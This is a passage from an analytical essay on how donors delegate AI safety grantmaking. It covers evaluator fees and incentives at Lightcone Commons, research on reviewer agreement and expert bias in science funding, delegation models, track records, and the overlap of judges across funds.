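The platform charges 3% on top of the evaluators' 2%, and lowers both fees for funders who give large amounts. If $45 million went through evaluators at the full rate, they would earn $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen. Discounts, waived fees and funders who choose their own projects would reduce this. Lightcone Commons expects evaluators to earn somewhat less than they would in industry but more than in almost any other non-profit work.

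Paying for evaluators' time makes sense, because the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were badly short of time. The fee also gives evaluators a reason to explain their reasoning and answer objections, since funders are less likely to follow someone whose reasoning they cannot see.

An evaluator earns a fee by winning a funder's trust, whether or not the grants work. Unlike the FTX Future Fund's payments to regrantors, the fee depends on grant quality only if funders notice that quality and change whom they follow. A research grant may take years to show results, but evaluators collect fees every round. Until the results are in, an evaluator can earn more by becoming better known, writing persuasively or recommending what funders already like.

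Evaluators can also lose money by giving honest advice. One who believes she has run out of good projects and tells a funder to keep the last $1 million loses $20,000. Habryka wants funders to work out when an evaluator's further recommendations stop being worth following, but funders rely partly on what the evaluator tells them about the projects.

Evaluators earn less for their time when they make small grants. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organisation or is divided equally among fifty people, although fifty applicants take much longer to investigate. Habryka himself thinks many of the most effective grants are small. Paying by the hour would remove this bias against small grants, but somebody would then have to decide how many hours an application deserves.

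It is unknown how strongly these incentives affect the evaluators. Most of them have other work, and some probably care much more about their reputation than about the fee. Mowshowitz worries instead that directing other people's money could make him and other evaluators less able to form accurate opinions. He says this has not happened to him at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but he plans to watch for it.

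### The first round

The first round grew well beyond the original estimate. In July Habryka expected funders to give $15–25 million and had seven evaluators confirmed. On 12 October Nathan Young, an evaluator who joined later, said the evaluators looked set to advise on $50 million. The platform's website then listed about $45 million, according to Manifund.

Lightcone Commons had planned to announce recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November it had published neither a total nor a list of grants, but that day Manifold Markets announced that Lightcone Commons' funders had decided to give the company $275,000. The Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund had both supported Manifold years earlier, so this grant did not identify a new recipient. The $45 million estimate and the news of the Manifold grant both came out before Lightcone Commons published a report on the first round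 on its website.

Under the rules in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders choose whether to publish their grants, and evaluators choose whether to publish their funding orders. A funder on the platform can compare evaluators in detail, but a small donor who wants to copy a good evaluator sees only what that evaluator publishes. Manifund, by contrast, publishes every regrant.

When a commenter complained that quarterly rounds could leave applicants waiting two to five months, Habryka replied that after the first round the average wait would be closer to two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds, with decisions in two to three weeks. By November the platform was aiming for a round every month and expected to close the second round in mid-December.

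Monthly rounds would suit applicants but could strain evaluators. Habryka's estimate of 20 to 30 hours per round assumed four rounds a year. A monthly round should bring fewer new applications, so total hours may not triple, but evaluators would have to revisit their rankings three times as often. Mowshowitz was already short of time. In July he planned a 2026 edition of his public guide to non-profits for donors, but he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he had not had time to update it.

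## What studies of science funding show about expert discretion

No published trial appears to compare AI safety delegates with one another or with donors who choose for themselves. The closest evidence comes from public agencies and foundations that fund science. These funders also rely on specialists to choose among projects, and many record each specialist's opinion. Researchers have used these records to study how often specialists agree, what changes when one person can overrule the others, and whether specialists who are close to a topic know more about it or simply favour it.

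### How often reviewers agree

Most science funders use peer review, in which several outside specialists score each application and the funder supports those with the best scores. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and analysed about two-thirds of them. They estimated that the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder. The rest of the variation came from factors such as how harshly a reviewer scores in general, her reaction to the particular proposal, or chance.

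Averaging several reviews helps. It preserves the differences between applications and, if the reviewers' errors are independent, divides the other variation by the number of reviewers. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies this formula to the funders with the least and most reliable reviews.

| Independent reviewers | Least reliable funder | Most reliable funder |
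|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 good. The Norwegian funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application and reached 0.50 to 0.65.

If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders resemble these reviewers, the average of all twelve scores would have a reliability near or above 0.75, but only if each recommender studied every application independently. In 2026 they had a nominal nine minutes per application. An average of three careful readers' scores would be much less reliable, and a single regrantor's judgment less reliable still. The comparison is rough. Recommenders have to weigh mathematics against journalism, which may be harder than ranking cancer studies. But applications to open calls in AI safety vary widely in quality, which raises reliability.

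Reliable scores can still be wrong, because the formula counts a mistake that all the judges share as reliability.

Among the Norwegian reviewers, hand-picked experts disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to disagree less. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the experts may have received more contentious applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* also reports no greater agreement between more expert reviewers. Pairs of reviewers in that study agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. These findings are awkward for hits-based giving, which depends on telling the best projects from the merely good.

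Agreement among reviewers is not always low. Reviewers of research proposals to the European Union's Marie Curie programme agreed closely, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, perhaps partly because the proposals were generally strong.

In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most reviewers were out of line only on some applications, so a funder probably could not solve the problem by dropping eccentric judges. This does not mean the reviewers were all equally good, because a reviewer who departs from the average may be right.

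### When one person can overrule the reviewers

The American agency ARPA-E, which funds risky energy research, collects peer reviews but does not have to follow them. It hires technical experts as programme directors, usually for three years. Each director designs a programme around a technical goal and recommends which projects to fund after reading the proposals, the outside reviews and the applicants' replies. The agency's head nearly always accepts these recommendations.

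*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. To measure how far directors departed from the reviewers, it compares the projects funded in each programme with those that would have been funded by average score alone. For example, a programme on car batteries funded 9 of 74 proposals, so the paper compares those nine with the nine highest-scoring ones. Of 165 finished projects across the agency, 55% would not have been funded by average score alone.

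Directors gave weight to reviewers' scores, and each extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. But they also favoured proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and a low score from another reviewer hardly deterred them. Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 was about 27 percentage points more likely to win funding than one with three 3s, although their averages are equal. Directors were free to choose any rule, and they behaved rather like the S-process, in which one excited recommender is enough.

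Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better than others with the same average score. This finding is less secure, because only 2% of reviews used the word and Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words in all.

#### Did the overruled reviewers turn out to be right?

Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference in early results between projects with low average scores and the rest. They checked for publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment. But 165 projects is a small sample. Low-scoring projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely.

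One result favours the sceptical reviewers. Projects that would have been rejected if judged by their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This was one of fifteen such comparisons, so it could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to dismiss a lone critic.

Even a precise finding of equal performance would have two possible explanations. Directors may have known something that made up for the low scores, or perhaps neither the scores nor the directors could predict which projects would succeed. Telling these apart would require knowing what became of the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, which Goldstein and Kearney could not observe.

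The study is still the closest parallel to regranting, because it concerns individuals who use their own judgment to spend somebody else's money. It supports the claim that such people choose different projects than a committee that averages scores would. It provides less evidence about whether AI safety regrantors choose well. ARPA-E's awards averaged $2.4 million, nearly a hundred times what Manifund's regrantors give to a typical project, and its directors managed the projects afterwards. The directors also had measurable targets, such as the cost of a battery per kilowatt-hour. When a director had a conflict of interest, another director took over the proposal, whereas Manifund has let a regrantor fund a project he was advising.

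#### Unused freedom and golden tickets

Discretion changes little if people do not use it. Staff at the US National Science Foundation could once spend up to 5% of its budget on exploratory projects without the usual peer review. According to the Good Science Project, they spent only about 0.6%, although an evaluation judged the grants highly successful. More than half of the FTX Future Fund's regrantors had likewise made no grants by June 2022. A budget alone does not create the conditions at ARPA-E, where staff described a culture that encouraged risk and directors could not stay long enough to benefit from a safe record.

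A "golden ticket", a more limited kind of discretion, lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal without the others' agreement. IFP, an American think tank, calls the idea promising and suggests that agencies pilot it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has worked in much the same way since 2019, with a budget instead of a ticket. Science agencies could learn from its experience if somebody followed up the grants that had only one supporter.

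Discussion can make a champion less willing to use her ticket. In field experiments with 369 evaluators at seven universities, *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* found that evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing harsher ones than to raise them after seeing kinder ones. The recommenders' debates in the S-process probably have the same effect. If people respond more to criticism than to praise, discussion will make a group more cautious even when both are equally well founded, though some of the critics who persuaded colleagues in 2021 may have been right about the dangers.

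Some scientists propose rejecting obviously poor applications and choosing among the rest by lottery, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). This would save effort where judges cannot tell applications apart. It suits AI safety less well where a project could do serious harm that only one specialist would notice, because the initial screening would have to catch it. A lottery among borderline applicants would also allow a fair test of results, as a commenter on the FTX Future Fund's June update suggested. But few AI safety funders have enough borderline applicants to get an answer quickly, and funders would still need to agree on what counts as success.

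### Whether judges who know a field favour it

In an experiment at an American medical school, specialists scored proposals in their own area more harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, recruited 142 researchers there to score 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each evaluator, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or what other evaluators thought.

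Boudreau and colleagues measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own publications. On a ten-point scale, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones did. The estimate controls for the proposal's quality and the evaluator's severity, and random assignment makes it likely that distance caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. Specialists also seemed better at distinguishing among the strongest proposals.

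A committee that averaged scores could therefore penalise the subjects its members know best. The same could happen in the S-process, even though each recommender has her own budget. An interpretability researcher may spot flaws in interpretability proposals that she would miss in policy proposals, and so give more of her budget to policy projects. This should be less of a problem at Lightcone Commons because its evaluators can ignore applications outside their areas.

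In the experiment, Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower, but among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel proposals may in fact be worse on average.

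Evaluators in the experiment disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. This is a problem for golden tickets and the S-process, because the usual argument for them is that unusual projects divide opinion, with a few judges loving what the rest dislike. If all the judges mark a strange idea down by a similar amount, none will champion it, and a rule that favors projects with a champion will not help. A funder would then have to look for judges who like unusual ideas, as ARPA-E seems to have done.

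The size of the awards makes this experiment more relevant to AI safety than most. The proposals averaged six pages and competed for prizes of $2,500, with a chance of larger grants later. But Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' actual quality, so they could not show that the harsher scores were more accurate. They also hid names, which removed the personal knowledge that regranting depends on.

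#### Reviewers who could see the names

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) studied committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose reviewers know who the applicants are. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Li tried to separate two reasons why an applicant with a close reviewer might do well. The reviewer might favour that kind of research, or might be able to tell that the research is good.

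Li tested for favouritism by comparing applicants whose work had been cited by permanent committee members with those cited by temporary members. Suppose two applicants have each been cited by two reviewers, but one applicant's reviewers are permanent members and the other's are temporary. The online appendix, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, reports that such applicants were of similar quality. If permanent members have more influence and the applicants they have cited win more often, merit is unlikely to be the reason. Li found that reviewers favoured work in their own area.

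Li found that committees with a close reviewer were better at picking research that other scientists later cited, which she took as a sign of the reviewer's knowledge. She estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association. Close reviewers were therefore both more biased and better informed, and their knowledge improved the choice of projects slightly more than their bias worsened it.

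The numerical estimate does not carry over to AI safety. Citations are an imperfect measure even in medicine, because the people who cite a paper often share the reviewer's taste for the subject, and much AI safety work, such as drafting rules for a legislature, may produce no citations at all. An NIH committee can also replace a reviewer who is close to a project with another competent biologist, but in a small field, excluding everyone close to a project may leave nobody who understands it. This is why the Long-Term Future Fund's managers sometimes preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation.

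That makes close judges more valuable in AI safety than at the NIH, but they are probably more biased too. Sharing a house with someone or having mentored them is a stronger tie than citing their paper. A regrantor also doesn't have to persuade anybody, whereas at the NIH the rest of the committee could resist a member's favouritism.

#### Where the findings conflict

Li found that closeness helps an applicant, while Boudreau and colleagues found that it hurts. The simplest explanation is that NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and the medical school's evaluators did not. People may be hard on ideas in their own field but generous to colleagues whose work they respect. Boudreau and colleagues also point out that NIH committees discuss applications openly, and that the two studies may cover different ranges of distance. If names are the reason, hiding them would remove some of the favour,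 but it would also stop reviewers from using what they know about an applicant's past work.

Reviewers are unsure how to use what they already know about applicants. In interviews for *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, a study of grants in the medical humanities and social sciences, some said it was almost impossible not to know people in their field. One worried that giving a familiar applicant credit for more than the application showed would be unfair to an applicant they didn't know. Another thought that knowing the lead researcher helped them make a better-informed judgment.

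*Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations*, a case study of a Norwegian call for AI research centres, suggests that committees mark down topics outside their expertise. This also seems to contradict the medical school experiment. But all the evaluators in that experiment were accomplished medical researchers, so even the most distant were fairly close to the subject. None was as far from the proposals as the software donor is from interpretability research, so the experiment cannot show whether she would be too generous or too harsh.

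Both main studies suggest that judges close to the work are better at telling strong projects from weak ones, although only Li could test this against later results. It is much less certain that this advantage outweighs their bias. Li found a small net benefit at a large agency that limits each reviewer's influence, but nobody has made a similar estimate for individual regrantors.

Li's estimate also covers only people who applied. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li warns that researchers who expect a biased decision may put less effort into their work and applications. She told the American Economic Association that a clubby field may also deter newcomers from entering it. A capable researcher with no friends among the regrantors may never ask for money, and records of submitted applications do not capture that loss.

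## Can a funder choose judges better than projects?

The studies of science funding suggest that people close to a field are better than outsiders at telling strong projects from weak ones. A donor can benefit from this only if she can find such people. If judging an interpretability researcher takes as much knowledge as judging interpretability research, delegating doesn't make her decision any easier. Hiring an adviser to choose the researcher would leave her with the same problem, because she would have to choose the adviser.

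This regress is a minor problem if the funder only needs someone who judges better than she does, but a much bigger one if she has to find the best judge available. Some simple models show how large the difference is.

### How much bias a donor can tolerate

Economists usually treat delegation as a trade-off between knowledge and bias. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asks whether a decision-maker should hand a decision to a better-informed agent or keep it and ask the agent for advice. He finds that delegating is better unless their aims differ too much relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

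Suppose the software donor is deciding how large a grant to make to the interpretability group. The best amount, θ, could be anywhere from $0 to $100,000, which the model writes as 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. Her loss is the square of the gap between what the group gets and θ. If she decides alone, she does best to give $50,000, and her average loss is the variance of θ:

average of (θ − ½)² = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

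A delegate who knows θ but is too fond of interpretability gives θ + b, so the funder's loss is always b². Delegating is better when b² is less than 1/12, so when b is below about 0.29. The funder can therefore accept a delegate who overspends by up to about $29,000 on every such grant.

A donor who knows more should accept less bias. If she can already narrow the best amount to a range $25,000 wide, the limit on b falls to about $7,000. Delegates also make mistakes. If a delegate's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of s, the loss from delegating becomes b² + s². A bias of $10,000 with an s of $25,000 gives a loss of 0.073, only slightly better than the donor's own guess.

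In this model, the donor does worse by asking for advice than by letting the adviser decide. Suppose the adviser always wants the group to get $10,000 more than the best amount. If he names a figure, the donor will subtract $10,000, and if he expects that, he will add $10,000 first. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains that in this kind of model, any difference in aims makes the decision-maker want to override the advice. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the best amount is above or below $30,000, after which she gives $65,000 or $15,000. Her average loss is 0.031, three times what it would be if she let him decide.

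The advantage of delegating over taking advice depends on having many possible grant amounts to choose from. *Accept or Reject* studies decisions with only two options and finds that, when the decision-maker is uninformed, advice and delegation lead to the same result. Many small regrants are close to yes-or-no decisions. A donor who asks a regrantor whether to pay for a student's conference trip may lose only time by keeping the final say.

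#### When the donor does not know the bias

To apply the rule, the donor must know b, which covers honest differences of belief as well as differences in values. She can ask a delegate whether he cares about the same risks she does. It is harder to find out whether he overrates his own field, partly because he may not know.

The funder does not need to know the exact size of the bias, however. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a decision-maker who knows only the direction of the bias and its maximum size. The rule that protects her best in the worst case is the one she would use if the bias were at that maximum.

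The donor can reduce the loss from a delegate's bias by capping the grant. If the delegate overspends by b, the best cap in the example is 1 − b, which lowers the average loss from b² to b² − 4b³/3. With the best cap, delegation beats the donor's own guess for any bias below $50,000, compared with $29,000 without a cap. If she knows only that the bias is at most $20,000, she can set the cap at $80,000. If the bias is $20,000, this cap reduces her average loss from 0.040 to 0.029. If the bias is only $10,000, the cap is lower than ideal, but her average loss is 0.010, the same as under full delegation.

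Manifund and the FTX Future Fund gave regrantors budgets, which are looser caps because they limit a person's total and not each grant. Both kinds of cap limit only overspending. A cap on grants to interpretability groups doesn't help the policy institute if the delegate never looks at the institute. This is a realistic danger because delegates choose what to investigate. In the model in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with full authority learns what he would most like to do, and then does it.

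Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict with the agent is extreme. This seems to favour Lightcone Commons, where nobody has a veto, over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. But in Dessein's model the agent is better informed than the person holding the veto, while the case for a gatekeeper in AI safety is that delegates who share the funder's aims can still make harmful mistakes.

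### Choosing one delegate from ten

So far the donor has had only one possible delegate. Suppose she has ten, whose skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Her impression of each has a correlation of r with his true skill. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if she picks the delegate who impresses her most, his expected advantage over the average of the pool is:

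1.54 × r

If r is 0.3, the advantage is 0.46, enough to put him ahead of about two-thirds of the pool, though he still has nearly a one-in-three chance of being below average. If she relies on a misleading signal, r could even be negative, and she would do better to choose at random.

But the donor mainly wants to know whether he will choose better than she would, and for that the quality of the pool matters too. Her whole gain is:

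(pool's average skill − her own skill) + 1.54 × r

The donor gets the first part even if she picks a delegate at random, and only the second part requires meta-expertise. To compare the two parts, we can measure a person's skill as the correlation between their impressions of projects and the projects' actual value. Suppose the donor's skill is 0.1 and the ten delegates' skills average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the results when each person picks one project out of ten.

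| Who picks the project | Skill | Value of the project, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| The donor | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A delegate drawn at random | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| The delegate who most impresses her (r = 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| The best of the ten delegates | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Handing the choice to a random delegate gains the donor 0.46, and using her impressions to pick the delegate adds another 0.07. If the delegates differed from each other twice as much, her impressions would add 0.14, still much less than the gain from delegating at random. These numbers are invented, and real project values are probably far more lopsided than a bell curve. But the pattern holds whenever the delegates are on average much better judges of projects than the donor and her impressions of them are weak.

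Under these assumptions, a donor can choose judges better than projects even if she isn't good at choosing judges. She only needs to know that the pool of judges as a whole evaluates projects better than she does. A donor who can't follow an interpretability paper has good reason to believe this about a group of interpretability researchers.

Jaan Tallinn chose the pool of judges at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund's staff chose the one at Manifund, and Oliver Habryka's organisation chose the one at Lightcone Commons. A donor who picks judges from these pools is still relying on someone else's ability to choose good judges.

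The first part of the gain can also be negative. If interpretability researchers all favour their own subject, they may be worse than the donor at dividing money between interpretability and law, even if they are much better at ranking interpretability projects. Choosing carefully among them would not help much, because they would all share the bias.

### What a track record can show

A donor could raise r by looking at past results, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice has. In hits-based giving, however, past results contain surprisingly little information. If 1 grant in 50 is a hit, the chance that a delegate makes 20 grants without one is:

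0.98²⁰ = 67%

For a delegate who is twice as good, with 1 hit in 25, it is:

0.96²⁰ = 44%

Suppose the donor initially thinks a delegate is equally likely to be ordinary or twice as good. Her confidence that he is the better kind should fall from 50% to 40% if 20 grants produce no hits, and rise to 63% if they produce at least one. If he is in fact twice as good, she would need to see roughly 290 grants, on average, before his record favoured that conclusion by 10 to 1. Ryan Kidd, Manifund's most active regrantor in its 2025 cycle, would take more than nine years to make that many at his recent pace. All 22 of Manifund's regrantors together had made 331 grants.

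Luck is even harder to recognise when a funder looks back over many delegates. If twenty ordinary delegates make 20 grants each, six or seven will probably have a hit, and there is a 71% chance that at least one will have two or more and so look like an exceptional judge. Manifund's claim about Timaeus has this weakness because Manifund picked the example in hindsight.

Manifund wants more of a feedback loop in which people who made good calls get more money to grant. The calculation suggests that such a loop would reward luck as well as skill for a long time. Manifund's staff also say they would love to have all their past regrantors back, with one possible exception. The staff may have chosen well from the start, but their view also means that three years of grants have given them little reason to prefer some regrantors to others.

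A donor could learn faster from outcomes that occur more often. Suppose an ordinary delegate's grantees deliver what they promised half the time and a better delegate's do so 65% of the time. About 50 grants would then be enough to tell the two apart with odds of 10 to 1. But the donor cares less about this measure, because a delegate can do well on it by funding safe projects.

### Giving What We Can's evaluations of evaluators

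Most donors have no time for such checks, and Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds, tries to make them on donors' behalf. Until 2023 it chose which evaluators to rely on by factors such as their reputation and whether their stated approach suited donors. Its *Why did you decide to more deeply investigate the third-party evaluators* argues that any organisation that passes on recommendations from only some evaluators is already judging evaluators implicitly, and might as well do so openly.

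Its researchers begin with a general list of questions and ask the evaluator for documents. They then identify the few questions that would settle whether to rely on the evaluator, and ask it to comment on them. They investigate until they think they can justify a decision either way. In 2023 this took about ten researcher-days for each organisation, including planning and correspondence. The researchers had little expertise in the evaluators' fields, so they asked outsiders to review their work and concentrated on aspects of grantmaking that require little knowledge of the subject.

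#### The 2023 verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and allocated half of a new Risks and Resilience Fund's budget to it. The researchers thought the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, could use a lot more money, and had no clearly better alternative. They wanted it to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster. They attributed both problems to the growth in applications.

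Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair, had described much the same problems that year. The researchers may have read her account. Even so, the match suggests that outsiders who know little about AI can recognise an overloaded committee, though it doesn't show that they can tell whether the committee's grants are good.

The other half of the money went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) explains how Giving What We Can assessed the fund. Longview had consulted two well-qualified advisers about one technical grant. Townsend could find no gap in Longview's reasoning, but he had to defer to Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. He and his colleagues already knew the recipient of another grant, so they could compare Longview's forecasts with public information, and they found that the grantee had done at least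 as well as predicted. They saw only one grant that Longview had rejected after thorough consideration, so they could say little about how well it rejected projects.

Townsend thought Longview's processes had less room for improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but he did not conclude that Longview's grants did more good. Giving What We Can found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund and split the money equally. In the selection model's terms, ten days of work on each fund was enough to decide that both belonged in the pool, but not to rank them.

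Giving What We Can was also far from neutral. It had started Longview's fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the fund's public reports. It handed over the fund's communications partway through the evaluation. Both organisations belonged to Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed all this and admitted that readers would still have to trust his team's judgment to a significant extent.

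#### One candidate out of eight

Giving What We Can did not evaluate either fund again after 2023. *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covers global health and animal welfare, and *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covers only global health, although by then the researchers were spending twice as long on each organisation. The 2023 verdict therefore still stood as the Long-Term Future Fund shrank to 20 grants in 2025.

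Then both funds announced that they were closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the team approached eight possible evaluators of work on catastrophic risks, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. The team expected results by December. Even if the results are good, it does not plan to put all the money into nuclear policy. It will probably hold most donations that arrive from October until it completes another set of evaluations in early 2027.

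The old verdict does not apply to the Transformative AI Fund, because the new fund has different managers and a slightly different remit. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* counts the old managers' seed grant to the new fund as a positive signal. This is the kind of referral Goldman describes, and it is only as reliable as the first judgment, which here was made in 2023.

EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the new fund in early 2027. The fund should have made a few months of grants by then. That will be far too few to include a meaningful number of hits, but it may be enough to judge whether the managers give sensible reasons and answer applicants on time.

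If no evaluator passes in 2027, Giving What We Can expects its own researchers to pick projects for the fund in consultation with experts, whom it would also have to choose. It adopted its present method because it could not evaluate individual charities itself.

### The same people in several programmes

The programmes share some of their judges, so a donor who lacks a trusted evaluator and looks for projects that several programmes support may be counting the same person's judgment more than once. The table lists people who have judged projects for more than one programme. Its sources include the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommenders for 2025, Manifund's list of Lightcone Commons evaluators, and Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, which names former managers.

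| Person | Long-Term Future Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Manifund | Lightcone Commons | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Manager | Recommender, 2021 | – | Founder and evaluator | – |
| Caleb Parikh | Manager | – | – | Evaluator | Adviser |
| Lowe Lundin | – | – | – | Evaluator | Head |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | – | Recommender in four rounds; speculator | – | Evaluator | – |
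| Nate Soares | – | Recommender, 2025 | – | Evaluator | – |
| Richard Ngo | – | – | Regrantor | Evaluator | – |
| Adam Gleave | Manager | – | Regrantor | – | – |
| Evan Hubinger | Manager | – | Regrantor | – | – |

At least six of the fifteen Lightcone Commons evaluators have judged projects for another programme. The number may be higher, because some recommenders are anonymous and the table leaves out most speculators. Judges can also share an employer. Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were a third of the judges for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track in 2025.

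When the same person supports a project in two programmes, the second endorsement tells the donor nothing new unless that person has learned something in between. Two people who think alike are a less extreme case. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the average of n judges is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between evaluators' errors (ρ) is 0.3, fifteen evaluators are as informative as 2.9 independent ones, and at 0.5 this falls to 1.9. Adding more evaluators hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent evaluators can never exceed 1/ρ. Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for these programmes, but it is probably fairly high in such a small field.

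In a likely example from Manifund's ledger, Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla each gave $30,000 in June 2025 to the research on AI systems that influence each other without contact. By early 2026 they were colleagues at the AI Futures Project. According to Manifund, Larsen had asked several people he trusted about the team and heard only praise. A donor who sees two grants and several good references may be seeing an opinion that a group of friends formed together.

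Discussion among judges makes their independence harder to measure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders adjust their curves after talking to one another, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers reached their April 2019 decisions through a mix of independent voting and consensus discussion, according to *Long-Term Future Fund*. Discussion may well improve the decisions, but the published grants reflect only what judges thought afterwards. A donor who wants to count independent opinions would need to know what each judge thought before the discussion.

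Shared judges also make an applicant less likely to get a second opinion. Lightcone Commons imported live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund when that fund closed, so Habryka and Parikh evaluated some applicants again, although thirteen other evaluators could disagree with them. But of the 34 people on Manifund's list of regrantors it would like to have, only Habryka and Ngo are Lightcone Commons evaluators. Grants from Manifund and Lightcone Commons are therefore probably more independent of each other than grants from two funds that share managers.

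### Comparing and replacing judges

The best answer to the regress is that a donor can correct a bad choice of judge. A judge makes decisions year after year, so the donor can use what she learns about one grant to decide whom to trust with the next. She has less chance to do this when she chooses projects herself, because a project may ask her for money only once. She can also spread the time she spends learning about a judge over many grants. The ten hours Habryka suggests for choosing evaluators would be hard to justify for a single $5,000 grant but worthwhile for several years of giving.

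A funder can compare two judges without knowing who is right. If they disagree about an application, she can use Goldman's indirect test and see which one answers the other's objections.

Replacing delegates based on their results works more slowly. Suppose a donor starts with twenty delegates, half of them ordinary and half twice as good, with the same hit rates as before. After each has made 20 grants, she dismisses everyone without a hit. About 63% of the remaining delegates will be the better kind, and after another 20 grants each and another round of dismissals, about 74% will be. Her hit rate rises from 3.0 per hundred grants to 3.3 and then 3.5, but the first round of dismissals also removes four or five of her ten good delegates. Her hit rate improves even if she knows nothing about the projects except which ones were hits.

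Giving What We Can's work in other fields shows that the process goes faster where results are easier to check. In 2023 it judged a programme of animal welfare grants slightly weaker than the alternative and did not recommend it. A year later it found that the programme had improved and gave half of its animal welfare budget to it. In 2024 it declined to recommend a global health fund run by Founders Pledge, because it found errors in some of the fund's cost-effectiveness estimates and because the senior researcher who managed the fund had just left. GiveWell passed the evaluation in both 2023 and 2025, and by the second had made progress on all three weaknesses from the first report.

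In AI safety, judges have rarely stayed in place long enough for anyone to compare their results. The FTX Future Fund collapsed before its first review, and both funds that Giving What We Can relied on announced their closure before it evaluated them a second time. Judges have changed mostly because they left, ran out of time or lost their funder, and seldom because of how their results compared.

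Evaluators often outlast their programmes, which makes their records somewhat easier to follow. A donor could track Habryka's or Mowshowitz's choices across programmes if each programme published who supported what, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not, and Lightcone Commons lets evaluators decide whether to disclose their choices.

Forecasts would shorten the wait. If a judge made five checkable predictions about each of 20 grants, such as whether the team would publish a result or hire the people it planned to, the donor would have 100 outcomes within a year or two instead of perhaps one hit. Longview's grantmakers sometimes make such forecasts, but in 2023 they checked them only when renewing a grant. Accurate predictions would show that a judge understands the people he funds, and a donor could verify them without any expertise in AI, but they would not prove that his grants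 reduce the risk from AI.
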